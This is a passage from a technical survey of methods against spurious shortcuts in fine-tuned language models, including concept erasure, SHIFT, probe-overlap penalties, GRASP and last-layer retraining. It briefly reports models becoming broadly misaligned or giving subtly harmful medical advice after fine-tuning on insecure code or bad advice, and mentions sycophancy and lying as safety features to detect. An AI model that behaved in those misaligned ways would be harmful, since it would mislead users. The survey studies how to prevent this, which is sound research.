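Another option is to remove the shortcut from every input, for instance by translating all passages into English in both training and use. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training* (Gui and Ji, 2025) applies a related idea to reasoning problems. Its method identifies the events in a problem and then intervenes on them to stop the model from relying on associations it learned in pretraining. Models with about 3 billion parameters, trained this way on only 100 examples, did better on unfamiliar problems than models with ordinary fine-tuning or larger models.

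If retraining is impossible, the developer can edit the input when the model is in use. Matton and colleagues had another model rewrite each biography as if it were about a man and about a woman, then averaged the classifier's two probabilities. In a second task, the classifier judged solutions to maths problems and the shortcut was the user's stated opinion of the solution. These are the average AUCs on test data with the correlation reversed:

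| | Occupation | Maths solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Confounded training, no edits | 0.378 | 0.077 |
| Confounded training, average over edits | 0.945 | 0.676 |
| Balanced training, no edits | 0.945 | 0.791 |

For occupations, averaging worked as well as balanced training, but its probabilities were less accurate (average calibration error of 0.151, compared with 0.078). Averaging also requires a known shortcut, a reliable editor and several runs of the classifier for every input.

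Those training sets weren't fully confounded. In Matton and colleagues' theory, a shortcut value *s* shifts the log-odds by a fixed amount:

λ(*s*) = log [P(*s* | label 1) / P(*s* | label 0)]

With probabilities of 95% and 5%, the shift is about 2.9 nats, and averaging preserves the correct ranking of the inputs. With perfect confounding, one of the probabilities is zero, so the shift is infinite and the theory no longer applies.

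Averaging a passage's scores across the two languages might still correct the errors of a fully confounded probe. With weights of (4, 2), code scores 10 in Spanish and −2 in English, which average to +4, and prose averages −4. The probe misclassifies English code and Spanish prose, but the averaged scores are right for all four combinations because the probe's weights include the code direction, even though language affects the score more. A fine-tuned model that had learned nothing about code would average zero for every passage.

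All of these edits require the developer to know what the shortcut is. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (2024) presents a method to look for unknown shortcuts by examining how fine-tuning changes a classifier's weights relative to the pretrained representations. The method is designed to work even if neither the training nor the validation data contain counterexamples.

Researchers at NC State (2025) found that models learned some shortcuts mainly from a few of the examples that contained them. The researchers remove those examples without first identifying the shortcut. This can't work for the Spanish code, because every code passage is in Spanish and removing the shortcut would mean removing all the code.

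## Can the shortcut be removed from the representation or the weight update?

A developer who can't fix the data can intervene inside the model. One approach deletes the shortcut feature from the activations, so that nothing computed from them can use it. The other keeps the feature in the activations but stops fine-tuning from making the model rely on it more. The choice matters when the model needs the feature for something else. A code classifier can do without information about language, but a chat assistant that lost it could no longer answer Spanish users in Spanish.

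### Erasing a direction

Linear concept erasure changes the activations so that no linear classifier can detect a given feature. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proves that this happens exactly when the average activation is the same for every value of the feature. If Spanish and English passages have the same average, no linear language detector can achieve a lower loss than one that gives every passage the same answer.

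Take the earlier example, in which Spanish shifts the activations by **a** = (3, 0) and code shifts them by **b** = (1, 2). The four cells then have these averages:

| | Spanish | English |
|---|---|---|
| **Code** | (2, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| **Prose** | (1, −1) | (−2, −1) |

With equal numbers of passages in all four cells, the Spanish and English averages differ by (3, 0). The simplest erasure sets the first coordinate to zero, which moves all code to (0, 1) and all prose to (0, −1). This removes the information about language and leaves code easy to detect, although the difference between code and prose activations shrinks from (1, 2) to (0, 2).

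The LEACE method erases the same direction but otherwise changes the activations as little as possible. It predicts the erased coordinate from what remains and fills in the prediction. Here the best prediction is half the second coordinate, so code moves to (0.5, 1) and prose to (−0.5, −1). The difference between them is (1, 2) again, and language is still undetectable. The general formula is

*r*(*x*) = *x* − *W*⁺*PW*(*x* − μ)

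where μ is the average activation, *W* whitens the activations, *P* projects them onto the feature's direction after whitening, and *W*⁺ undoes the whitening. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that removing a feature by subtracting its direction, a common way of steering models, is the special case in which the activations are already centred and whitened.

Filling in the coordinate doesn't recover lost information. Suppose **b** is (3, 0.5), which points almost the same way as **a**. Erasure leaves only the second coordinate, where code and prose are just 0.5 apart. If passages within each cell vary by a standard deviation of 1 in that coordinate, code and prose overlap heavily. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) proves that the choice of filling makes no difference to a linear classifier retrained afterwards without regularisation.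 The choice can matter if the classifier is regularised or stays fixed, and for those cases the paper gives a method that preserves the covariance between the activations and the intended label. No such method exists when the two directions coincide. If **b** were (2, 0), for example, erasing language would also erase the whole difference between code and prose.

### Erasure on confounded data

Confounding can make the estimated directions coincide even when the model represents the features separately. If a developer estimates the language direction using only Spanish code and English prose, the difference between the two averages is **a** + **b**, or (4, 2). Erasing that direction gives the two training classes the same average, so a linear probe trained on them can't learn to detect code.

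*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) found a related failure in methods that train a probe to detect the unwanted concept, then remove the direction the probe uses. The paper proved that such a probe can also use the intended feature, even when the concept alone would give it perfect accuracy. In the experiments, removal destroyed more of the intended feature as its correlation with the concept grew, until the main classifier's accuracy fell to chance.

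The developer should therefore estimate the direction from texts in which code doesn't vary with language, such as Spanish and English news articles. The Spanish and English averages differ by (3, 0). A probe trained on the confounded passages after erasing that direction gives the right answer in all four cells. This needs language labels but no new labels for code. However, the Spanish articles are also conflict cases, so the developer could simply label them Y and add them to the training set.

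Partial confounding causes a subtler problem. In the earlier set with 950 confounded passages and 50 counterexamples, the Spanish and English averages differ by **a** + 0.9**b**. Erasure reduces this sum to zero, so whatever remains of **a** must equal −0.9 times whatever remains of **b**. Measured in units of the remaining code difference, the cells now lie at these points on a line:

| | Spanish | English |
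|---|---|---|
| **Code** | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| **Prose** | −0.95 | −0.05 |

The overall averages for Spanish and English are both zero, as the method guarantees. But 95% of the passages now lie at 0.05 or −0.05, where code and prose are almost indistinguishable. Language is also easy to identify among the code passages, because the English ones lie much further from zero than the Spanish ones.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that this conflict is unavoidable when the two features are correlated. Erasing one across the whole dataset then either destroys the linear signal for the other or leaves the erased feature readable within at least one class. The paper instead measures the language difference separately within code and within prose, and erases only those differences. In the example both differences are (3, 0), so **b** survives.

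He and colleagues tested this on chest X-rays, where a chest tube is a shortcut for diagnosing a collapsed lung. After ordinary LEACE, an attacker trained on all the images detected tubes less well than guessing from the diagnosis alone, which would usually count as success. Yet tubes were still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. The new method recovered most of the diagnostic performance that linear probes had lost under LEACE, without notably worse leakage. It requires labels for both features and examples of all four combinations of the two, so it can't help with fully confounded data.

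Leftover information of this kind may explain a result from Belrose and colleagues. They erased gender from BERT's activations on short biographies and used a classifier to predict each person's profession. They measured bias as the gap between women and men in the classifier's success at recognising a profession. Erasure reduced the gap from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. When they refitted the classifier on the erased activations, accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the gap grew to 0.158.

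The guarantee also covers only linear classifiers. Later layers of a language model are nonlinear and may recover information that a linear probe can't. Belrose and colleagues therefore extended erasure to every layer and tested it on parts of speech, such as noun and verb. LLaMA 7B's text-prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing the same number of random directions had no effect. Parts of speech are an extreme case, but the result shows that deleting a feature the model relies on can do a lot of damage.

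### Choosing features by hand

Erasure requires labels for the shortcut. SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming) replaces these labels with a person's judgement of the model's internal features. It uses sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite activations as combinations of a few features from a very large set. Many of these features respond to something recognisable, such as female pronouns.

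The developers of SHIFT tested it on biographies in which gender and profession were perfectly confounded. The training set held only male professors and female nurses. They trained linear classifiers on two models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and identified the features that most affected each classifier's answers. For Pythia there were 67, of which they judged 55 irrelevant to profession. They set those to zero and then retrained the classifier on the same confounded biographies. These are the accuracies on a balanced test set, along with accuracy in the worst of the four groups:

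| Classifier | Pythia | Pythia, worst group | Gemma | Gemma, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded training | 61.9% | 24.4% | 67.7% | 18.2% |
| Random features removed | 61.8% | 24.4% | 67.3% | 18.0% |
| Selected features removed | 88.5% | 76.0% | 76.0% | 50.0% |
| Selected features removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 89.0% | 95.0% | 92.9% |
| Balanced training | 93.0% | 91.9% | 95.0% | 93.1% |

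(An account of an earlier version gives 63% for the first Pythia figure.) Removal followed by retraining matched the overall accuracy of training on balanced data, without using any labelled counterexamples. Retraining on confounded data was safe because the classifier no longer had access to most of the information that distinguished men from women.

A later replication on Pythia showed that the task was easier than it looked. Ten of the 55 features came from the embedding layer, where a token's vector doesn't depend on its context. Removing only those ten gave 85.6% accuracy without retraining, almost as good as removing all 55. Removing the other 45 gave 84%, but worst-group accuracy was 58.5%, compared with 72.3% for the ten.

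The replicators did not need the autoencoder. They deleted pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies and trained an ordinary probe on the remaining text. The probe reached 93.7% on an early layer, but only 86.5% on the original experiment's layer. They thought this discredited the test, not the method. A developer can delete "she" and "Mrs" from a text, but there is no comparable list of words for sycophancy. The replicators knew of no study that had used such methods to separate safety-relevant features, such as sycophancy and correctness in a reward model.

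Automating the judgement doesn't fully solve the problem of finding an unknown shortcut. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) reports good results with a single autoencoder, where the original experiment needed many. It also adds a language model that filters the features, but the selection procedure already uses information about the shortcut. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) still tests on the biographies and relies on people to pick out the gender features.

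### Keeping the two directions apart

Training can also discourage a model from representing the intended feature and the shortcut along similar directions. Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, fits one probe for the label and another for the shortcut at every layer, and measures their overlap as

|cos(*w*_label, *w*_shortcut)|

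where *w* stands for a probe's weights. The value is 0 for perpendicular directions and 1 for parallel ones. For **a** = (3, 0) and **b** = (1, 2), it is about 0.45. Singh proposes the overlap as a warning sign during fine-tuning, and adds a penalty on it to the training loss.

The experiments used two models with about a billion parameters and three shortcuts, each of which matched the label in 99% of training examples. Accuracy on test data without the shortcut, or with the shortcut balanced across labels, was:

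| Shortcut | Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital letters | Llama 3.2 1B | 69.6% | 79.6% |
| Capital letters | Gemma 3 1B | 61.2% | 71.2% |
| Word overlap | Llama 3.2 1B | 80.2% | 90.2% |
| Word overlap | Gemma 3 1B | 81.3% | 91.3% |
| "Speaker 1" or "Speaker 2" at the start | Llama 3.2 1B | 86.0% | 85.8% |
| "Speaker 1" or "Speaker 2" at the start | Gemma 3 1B | 88.2% | 88.0% |

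Probes could easily detect the speaker prefix, but its direction was nearly perpendicular to the label's. Singh concludes that a shortcut does harm when the two directions align, and that the penalty helps only then. The accuracy results only partly support this. With the prefix, Llama's accuracy was 14 points lower when the shortcut was missing, almost the same as the 15-point gap for word overlap. Low alignment therefore doesn't mean that the model ignores the shortcut.

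The improvements also need replication. All four are exactly 10.0 points, which would be very unlikely in four separate training runs, and the plots that should show variation between runs are labeled "illustrative". The method also requires a balanced set of examples labeled for both features, which a developer could use as counterexamples instead.

Counterexamples are hard to find automatically, as one comparison in the same experiments shows. Just Train Twice trains a model, collects the examples it gets wrong, and gives them more weight in a second round. With capital letters as the shortcut, Llama got only 7 of 10,000 training examples wrong, so the second round had almost no examples to give more weight.

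### Blocking the update

GRASP (gradient projection of associated spurious patterns) requires no labels for the shortcut and deletes nothing from the model. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, designed it for cases like emergent misalignment, where nobody predicted what the model would pick up. (Inoculation prompting can reduce the same misalignment, but the developer has to describe the unwanted behaviour.)

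The method relies on the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of simple patterns. Each pattern reads one direction *v* from a layer's input, writes one direction *u* to its output, and has a strength called its singular value. GRASP works as follows:

1. Fine-tune the model with LoRA as usual.
2. For each adapted weight matrix, find the strongest pattern in the update and save its *u* and *v*.
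3. Discard the update and start again from the pretrained model.
4. At every step of the new training run, subtract the saved pattern from the gradient *g* of that matrix:

*g* ← *g* − (*u*ᵀ*gv*) *uv*ᵀ

Suppose the weight matrix is 2×2 and *u* and *v* are both (1, 0). Then *u*ᵀ*gv* is the top-left entry of the gradient, and the subtraction sets that entry to zero. Training can still change the other three weights, but the top-left weight keeps its pretrained value. The model therefore keeps any existing use of that pattern, and fine-tuning can't strengthen it. In practice, the optimiser adds a little of the pattern back to the update. In the medical experiment described below, the pattern's share of the update was on average 49 times smaller than after ordinary fine-tuning.

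The strongest pattern is the shortcut only under three assumptions:

- The shortcut is coherent, so every training example pushes the weights in the same direction and only the size of the push varies.
- The task is complex, so its own pushes spread over many directions of similar strength.
- The shortcut is surprising. The pretrained model doesn't expect it to accompany the task, so learning it takes a much larger push than learning the task does.

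Gilligan-Lee and colleagues prove that the pattern they find then matches the true one to a degree of at least

1 − 2*T*/(*S*√*r*) − (a term that shrinks as the dataset grows)

where 1 is a perfect match, *S* is the size of the average push from the shortcut, *T* is the size of the average push from the task, and *r* is the number of directions over which the task spreads. If the shortcut pushes five times as hard as the task and the task spreads over 16 directions, the match is at least 0.9, apart from the last term. If they push equally hard and the task uses a single direction, the bound is −1 and guarantees nothing.

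An earlier experiment on insecure code gives the third assumption some support. When the training data presented the same insecure code as teaching material, the fine-tuned model didn't become broadly misaligned. Acting as a helpful teacher is presumably close to how a pretrained assistant already behaves, so that framing requires little learning.

### What GRASP achieved

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues tested GRASP on three datasets. A 32-billion-parameter coding model learned to write insecure code, and a 1.5-billion-parameter chat model learned to give subtly bad medical advice. In the third test, the same small model learned from financial posts on Reddit, 70% of which leaned politically right. The unwanted effect was misaligned answers to unrelated questions in the first two tests, and right-leaning answers on other political topics in the third:

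| Training data | Unwanted effect, ordinary | Unwanted effect, GRASP | Task performance, ordinary | Task performance, GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code (32B) | 4.0% | 0.0% | 93.9% | 92.3% |
| Medical advice (1.5B) | 2.7% | 0.5% | 2.28 out of 5 | 2.28 out of 5 |
| Financial posts (1.5B) | 0.473 | 0.397 | 0.77 out of 5 | 0.99 out of 5 |

The misalignment rates exclude incoherent answers. With those included, the rate for insecure code fell from 59.1% to zero. Task performance for insecure code is the share of completions with a vulnerability, since the task was to write insecure code.

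On insecure code, GRASP also did better than a version that used labelled answers to find the direction. After one pass through the data, that version reduced misalignment to 0.6%, but task performance was only 78.8%. After two passes, task performance recovered to 93.6%, but misalignment rose back to 3.3%. An existing method that deletes chosen directions from the activations during training left misalignment at 0.5% and task performance at 84.8%.

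The medical results show the drawbacks of deletion more clearly. Removing the direction from the activations only at inference reduced misalignment to 0.3%, slightly below GRASP's rate. But the model refused to answer 65 of 800 general questions, and its score for giving the kind of medical advice it had learned fell to 1.18. Removing the direction during training left 1.3% misalignment but raised the task score to 2.85. So GRASP was not the best on every measure, and its fivefold reduction in misalignment amounts to fewer than 20 answers out of 800.

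The political result is the weakest of the three. Before fine-tuning, the model scored 0.336 for right-leaning answers and 1.69 for the substance of its financial advice. GRASP undid more than half of the political drift. With GRASP, the model also scored better on substance than with ordinary fine-tuning, but its financial advice was still worse than before training.

### Who identifies the shortcut?

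Each method has its own way of deciding what to remove:

| Method | What identifies the shortcut | What it needs besides confounded data |
|---|---|---|
| LEACE | Labels for the shortcut | Texts in which the features vary separately |
| Erasure within each class | Labels for both features | Examples in all four cells |
| SHIFT | A person who inspects internal features | Sparse autoencoders for the model |
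| Overlap penalty | Labels for both features | A balanced set of examples |
| GRASP | The strength of a pattern in the weight update | Nothing |

The last row can't fully answer the question, because confounded data don't show which feature the developer wants. Given the same passages, GRASP would produce the same model for a team building a code detector as for a team building a language identifier. If that model classifies by code, the team that wanted a language identifier has a model that relies on the shortcut. GRASP avoids this ambiguity only by assuming that the shortcut dominates the update.

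That assumption is plausible for a lie detector, since lying is among the weakest features. When the intended feature is the dominant one, the theorem gives no guarantee, but GRASP still subtracts the strongest pattern. It would then block the intended feature and leave the model to learn the shortcut.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues recommend looking for a clear gap between the first and second singular values, and inspecting the strongest pattern before removing it. In the medical and political tests, the first value averaged 2.3 and 2.8 times the second, respectively. A gap like this shows that one pattern dominates, but a person still has to judge what that pattern represents, as with SHIFT.

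For a simple classifier, the strongest pattern may contain both features. Suppose a single weight matrix turns activations into scores for X and Y. Training on Spanish code and English prose changes the matrix so that activations along **a** + **b** raise the score for X relative to Y. If every passage lies at its class average, all the gradients have this pattern. GRASP would then subtract everything, and the model would learn neither code nor language. The outcome would be less extreme in a real model, which has many matrices and passages that vary. But a task with two labels and one simple rule still fits the assumption of complexity poorly. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues tested GRASP only on tasks in which the model writes varied text.

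## Do larger models and better base representations help?

Besides deleting a feature or blocking part of an update, a developer can start from a different model. A larger model might represent the intended feature better, rely on that feature by default when the data are confounded, or respond better to a prompt or a few counterexamples. Improving in one of these ways doesn't guarantee improvement in the others.

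A larger model can represent the intended feature better and still produce a probe that follows the shortcut by a wider margin. In the earlier example, with **a** = (3, 0) for language (the shortcut) and **b** = (1, 2) for code (the intended feature), the probe gives Spanish prose a score of (9 − 5)/2 = 2 and follows language. Suppose both shifts are twice as long in a larger model, while the random variation between passages stays the same. Code is then easier to detect, but the score rises to (36 − 20)/2 = 8.

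### The ranking in other models

The feature-strength researchers repeated 100 of their contests in four other models and compared the rankings with those from Qwen3-1.7B. For probes, the rank correlation was 0.98 to 0.99 in every model. For fine-tuning, it was 0.92 for Qwen3-8B, 0.87 for OLMo-2-7B, 0.86 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.82 for Qwen3-32B, which is 19 times as large as Qwen3-1.7B.

A larger model is therefore unlikely to change which of two features a probe follows, unless the two are close. The figures for fine-tuning are lower, so a larger model could change more there. The largest model has the lowest correlation, but this is weak evidence of a trend because the confidence intervals are wide and only one model is that large. The study is also inconsistent about whether this comparison covered all 37 features or the earlier set of 21, which matters because probes and fine-tuning disagree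 most on the features added later.

In a separate experiment that tested the safety features directly, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on the same passages. Every safety feature became stronger relative to its competitors. The gain was large for harmful advice and smaller for the others, which mostly stayed near the bottom of the ranking. Explicit prompting worked well for all the safety features, even lying. The mean-pooled probe again responded less. Model size may not be the only cause of these gains, since Qwen3.6 is a later version than Qwen3 and its pretraining probably differs.

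Learning from examples in the prompt also seems to need a larger model. Qwen3-1.7B could barely classify passages this way, and its margins were about six times smaller. Its ranking of features was still similar to the one from fine-tuning (a correlation of about 0.63 over 32 pairs). Larger vision-language models were also easier to steer with prompts. But not every method improves steadily with size. The "quarantine" documents had mixed results in the largest model.

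### An older dispute about size

Researchers disagreed about whether larger models help well before these experiments. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, trained image classifiers of different sizes and gave extra weight to the rare groups in which the shortcut fails. They then measured error on the worst group, the one with the highest error rate. On photographs of faces, where gender was the shortcut for hair colour, the smallest network had a worst-group error of 25.6%. The largest networks made no errors in training, but their worst-group error at test was more than 60%. On photographs of birds, the lowest worst-group error was 26.6% for a small model, compared with 42.4% for models large enough to fit every training example.

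Their explanation is that a large model can memorise the examples its rule gets wrong, and that training favours the rule that leaves the fewest to memorise. In the earlier set of 950 confounded passages and 50 counterexamples, using language leaves 50 passages to memorise. If the signal for code is so noisy that a model would misread 100 passages, using code leaves 100, so training favours language. A small model can't memorise the 50 counterexamples, and their extra weight means that getting them wrong would increase the loss too much, so it has to use code.

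Simulations supported this account. Larger models no longer did worse when all the groups were the same size, or when Sagawa and colleagues replaced the shortcut with noise. Discarding most of the confounded examples also helped, and a large model trained on less than 5% of the data did about as well as a small one trained on all of it. This is hard to reconcile with the feature-strength study, in which the number of counterexamples mattered rather than their share. The two studies used very different models and data. A developer with few counterexamples could reasonably try both approaches.

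Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) concluded in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* that larger models do no harm and sometimes help. Larger pretrained models made fewer errors in the worst group on the bird photographs, as did larger BERT models when judging whether one sentence implies another. Size made little difference on faces. Models trained from scratch didn't improve with size on any task.

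The two results are compatible, because Pham and colleagues used ordinary training, without extra weight for rare groups. Sagawa and colleagues also tried ordinary training and found high error in the worst group at every model size. Larger size became harmful when they gave rare groups extra weight to reduce that error.

*Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners* (2023) reports that larger models lost more accuracy than smaller ones during in-context learning when the examples in the prompt contained a shortcut. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) describes a public contest for tasks on which larger models do worse, which received 99 submissions and awarded 11 prizes. On some of these tasks, models repeated memorised text instead of following the prompt.

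The survey *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024) suggests that larger models are better at learning a new relation between inputs and labels from examples, so they also learn a shortcut better if the examples contain one. If so, larger models should also benefit more from counterexamples in the prompt, and the quality of the examples should matter more as models grow.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

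Newer experiments on language models mostly find that size alone doesn't remove a shortcut. The clearest comparison is in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, which fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo-2 to complete facts such as the country a place belongs to. Each type of fact always came in its own sentence pattern, so pattern and subject were perfectly confounded. At test, the same facts also appeared in patterns that belonged to other subjects:

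| Share of correct answers | 1B | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual pattern | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Another subject's pattern | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| Usual pattern, paraphrased | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Another subject's pattern, paraphrased | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.50 |

The larger models handled a paraphrase of the usual pattern much better, but the 13B model lost as much accuracy as the 1B model when the pattern came from another subject. Greater skill with language didn't reduce reliance on the shortcut, and nothing in the training data distinguished the shortcut from the intended feature.

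Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, found no benefit from size even with partial confounding. They trained models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters on biographies of invented people, in which surnames predicted facts such as birth city, with a probability the researchers set. They then taught the models to answer "I don't know" about unfamiliar people. As the correlation grew stronger, the models recalled fewer facts about people they had learned about and guessed more often about unfamiliar people. However, even the largest of these models is small by current standards.

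They also looked for the same problem in the existing models GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Linear probes and other methods of detecting false answers did worse when the names in the question and the answer appeared together more often on Wikipedia. For the most closely associated names, most methods were barely better than guessing. This evidence is weaker because how often names appear together is only a rough measure of a spurious correlation, and the researchers couldn't vary it.

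Vision-language models have the same weakness. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 of them on 124 shortcuts found in real images, and even the best often relied on them. Fine-tuning on synthetic examples helped with shortcuts absent from the training set but reduced overall performance. So a model may be able to learn to use more of the evidence in general, which would help developers who can't list every shortcut in advance.

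The best evidence that larger models help comes from the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, whose safety features became more competitive without any steering. The gain was modest, and none of these experiments includes the strongest models of 2026.

### Retraining only the last layer

A model that follows the shortcut may still represent the intended feature. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this on the bird photographs, with a network that had been pretrained on other images. They varied how often the background matched the type of bird in the training data, then measured accuracy in the worst group:

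| Background matches bird in training | Ordinary photographs | Background removed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

When background and bird type were perfectly confounded in the training data, the network misclassified most of the worst group. On images with the background removed, the same network recognised the birds almost as well as one trained on balanced data. It had learned the intended feature, but its last layer gave the background too much weight.

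That suggests a developer could repair the model after the usual training by replacing its last layer with one fitted on a small dataset in which all four cells are equally common. The other layers stay fixed, so this amounts to training a linear probe on the fine-tuned model's activations. For the Spanish code, the new layer would need some Spanish prose and English code, but perhaps far fewer passages than full fine-tuning would.

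Retraining the last layer also worked on text. With BERT, it raised worst-group accuracy from 65.9% to 74.7% on judging whether one sentence implies another, and from 55.6% to 70.1% on detecting toxic comments. Group DRO reached 77.7% and 69.9% on the same tasks. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) found that most of group DRO's benefit comes from better last-layer weights rather than better features.

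Last-layer retraining can't replace counterexamples, although later studies reported gains even when the new layer was trained on data that were still unbalanced. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) found no improvement when the new data had the same balance of groups as the original training set. The methods that seemed to work without balanced groups were indirectly giving rare groups more influence, for instance by giving more weight to examples the model got wrong.

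It also fails if the intended feature is missing from the activations. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks from scratch on images with an easy shortcut (a handwritten 0 or 1) in the top half and a harder intended feature in the bottom half. When the shortcut perfectly predicted the label in training, the networks got 0% accuracy in the worst group. A new linear classifier on their activations could still recover the intended feature when the bottom half showed a different pair of digits or an item of clothing, but not when it showed a car or a truck. *Freeze then Train* (2022) similarly finds, in theory, that ordinary training learns the intended feature only if that feature is much less noisy than the shortcut.

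### When the features never form

*Facts in Stats* (Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis, 2025) produced this failure in small language models by changing only the variety of the pretraining data. The data combined 100 artificial facts, each a pair of tokens, with ten templates that determined the surrounding text. Each fact appeared in one template at low diversity and nine at high diversity, but the models saw it about equally often in both conditions. The test was whether a model could handle a fact in a template where it hadn't seen that fact.

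Models trained on low-diversity data did badly on this test. Retraining their last layer on highly diverse data barely helped, because the layers below hadn't learned to separate facts from templates. But when Behnia and colleagues froze the lower layers of a model trained on highly diverse data, a new last layer learned the task perfectly from low-diversity data alone.

A larger model wouldn't necessarily have solved the problem. The same network could generalise when its training data were diverse, so it had enough capacity, and results were similar with one layer and with ten. Models trained on more diverse data took longer to learn the facts, however, so an intermediate level of diversity worked best when training was short.

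The high-diversity model's performance dropped when its lower layers were allowed to change during further training on low-diversity data. Fine-tuning a well-pretrained model on confounded passages could likewise damage the feature that later steering depends on.

Other evidence suggests that fine-tuning usually changes a model less than this. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024) built small models that could count one letter in a string and fine-tuned them to count another. In some of the data, the two counts always differed by the same amount. For example, if every string has two more b's than a's, a model that already counts a's can get the number of b's by adding 2, a shortcut that fails on strings with a different gap.

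They found that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" of this kind around an existing ability and leaves the ability almost unchanged. Removing a few weights or neurons, or training for a few steps on the original task, could bring back the old behaviour. A linear probe could still read the old answer from the activations. Experiments on a model trained on children's stories gave similar results.

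If a model already represents the intended feature, that feature probably survives fine-tuning on confounded data. But the model's ability to detect the shortcut survives too, and later training could make the model rely on the shortcut again. Jain and colleagues limited their claims to fine-tuning with small learning rates, which may be why they saw less damage than Behnia and colleagues did. Neither experiment used a large language model, so the risk for such models is hard to judge.

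### What pretraining can decide

Even a well-pretrained model doesn't reliably avoid a biased dataset. Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, propose the rule of thumb that pretraining helps a model with inputs unlike its fine-tuning data but doesn't correct biases within those data. They prove a version of this for logistic regression. Fine-tuning by gradient descent ends at the weights

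*w* = *w*\_data + (the part of *w*\_start perpendicular to the fine-tuning data)

where *w*\_start holds the pretrained weights and *w*\_data depends only on the fine-tuning data. In every direction in which the data vary, the result is the same whatever the starting point. Pretraining affects only the remaining directions.

Applied to the Spanish code, the theorem has a surprising consequence. If every passage lies at its class average, the training activations vary only along **a** + **b** = (4, 2), and fine-tuning can't change the weights in the perpendicular direction (−1, 2). Here are two possible results:

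| Weights | Spanish code | English prose | Spanish prose | English code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 2), nothing left from pretraining | +10 | −10 | +2 | −2 |
| (3, 4), with (−1, 2) left from pretraining | +10 | −10 | −1 | +1 |

Both classifiers label the training passages identically, but the first uses language and the second uses code. With perfect confounding, pretraining can therefore determine whether the model learns the intended feature or the shortcut. Once the training data include counterexamples, the data vary in both directions, so they determine the weights instead of pretraining. The rule that pretraining doesn't fix biases therefore applies most clearly to partial confounding.

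The theorem assumes that the training loss has a minimum, but it has none when a boundary separates the classes perfectly. The part of the weights along (4, 2) then keeps growing, and in this example the classifier switches back to language once that part is more than 1.5 times as large. Long training could thus erase a helpful preference from pretraining.

The experiments used image models and measured how much better a pretrained model did than expected from its accuracy on ordinary test data. Pretraining gave almost no such benefit when a coloured tint matched the label in training but not at test, but a large one when the test images had tints that were absent from training. These results are compatible with Pham and colleagues' results on birds, since a larger pretrained model can get more of the worst group right by being better at the task overall.

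Pretraining reduced the amount of clean data needed in an experiment by Cohen-Wang and colleagues. They took photographs of women and edited each one to change the hair between blond and another colour, so that only hair colour predicted the label. A pretrained model fine-tuned on 64 of these images was more robust than one fine-tuned on the full set of more than 160,000 faces, and it also worked on photographs of men. Models trained from scratch needed many more edited images to reach similar accuracy. Language models may benefit in the same way. Tu and colleagues argued in 2020 that when pretraining helps a language model avoid shortcuts, it does so by letting the model generalise from the few counterexamples in the data.

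### Which failures scale can repair

A larger or better-pretrained model is most useful when the smaller one lacks an ability. If a model can't distinguish a sycophantic reply from honest agreement, neither naming sycophancy in the prompt nor training a new last layer will help. Both methods can work on a model that has learned the distinction, and it should need fewer counterexamples. A larger model won't necessarily learn it, since the pretraining data also have to show the feature in varied enough contexts.

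Using a larger model can't resolve which feature the developer intended, because a code detector and a language identifier both still fit the same confounded passages. A larger model can make a wrong default easier to change, but someone still has to supply the prompt or the counterexamples.

The cross-model results also suggest that developers can save compute by testing for shortcuts on a small model. Probe rankings barely change between models, so a small model can show which shortcuts are likely to beat the intended feature in a probe. For fine-tuning, a small model is a reasonable first screen, but the final model needs its own test on conflict cases, especially if the intended feature is one of the safety behaviours that gained strength at 27 billion parameters.

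## When is a probe the better choice, and when is fine-tuning?

The feature-strength study concluded that fine-tuning may be easier to steer than a probe, because naming the intended feature or making it more pronounced changed fine-tuned models far more than it changed probes. *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)* (Clymer, Baker and colleagues, 2023), an older benchmark, seems to favour probes, because several methods based on a model's internal representations generalised better than LoRA fine-tuning.

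### What GENIES measured

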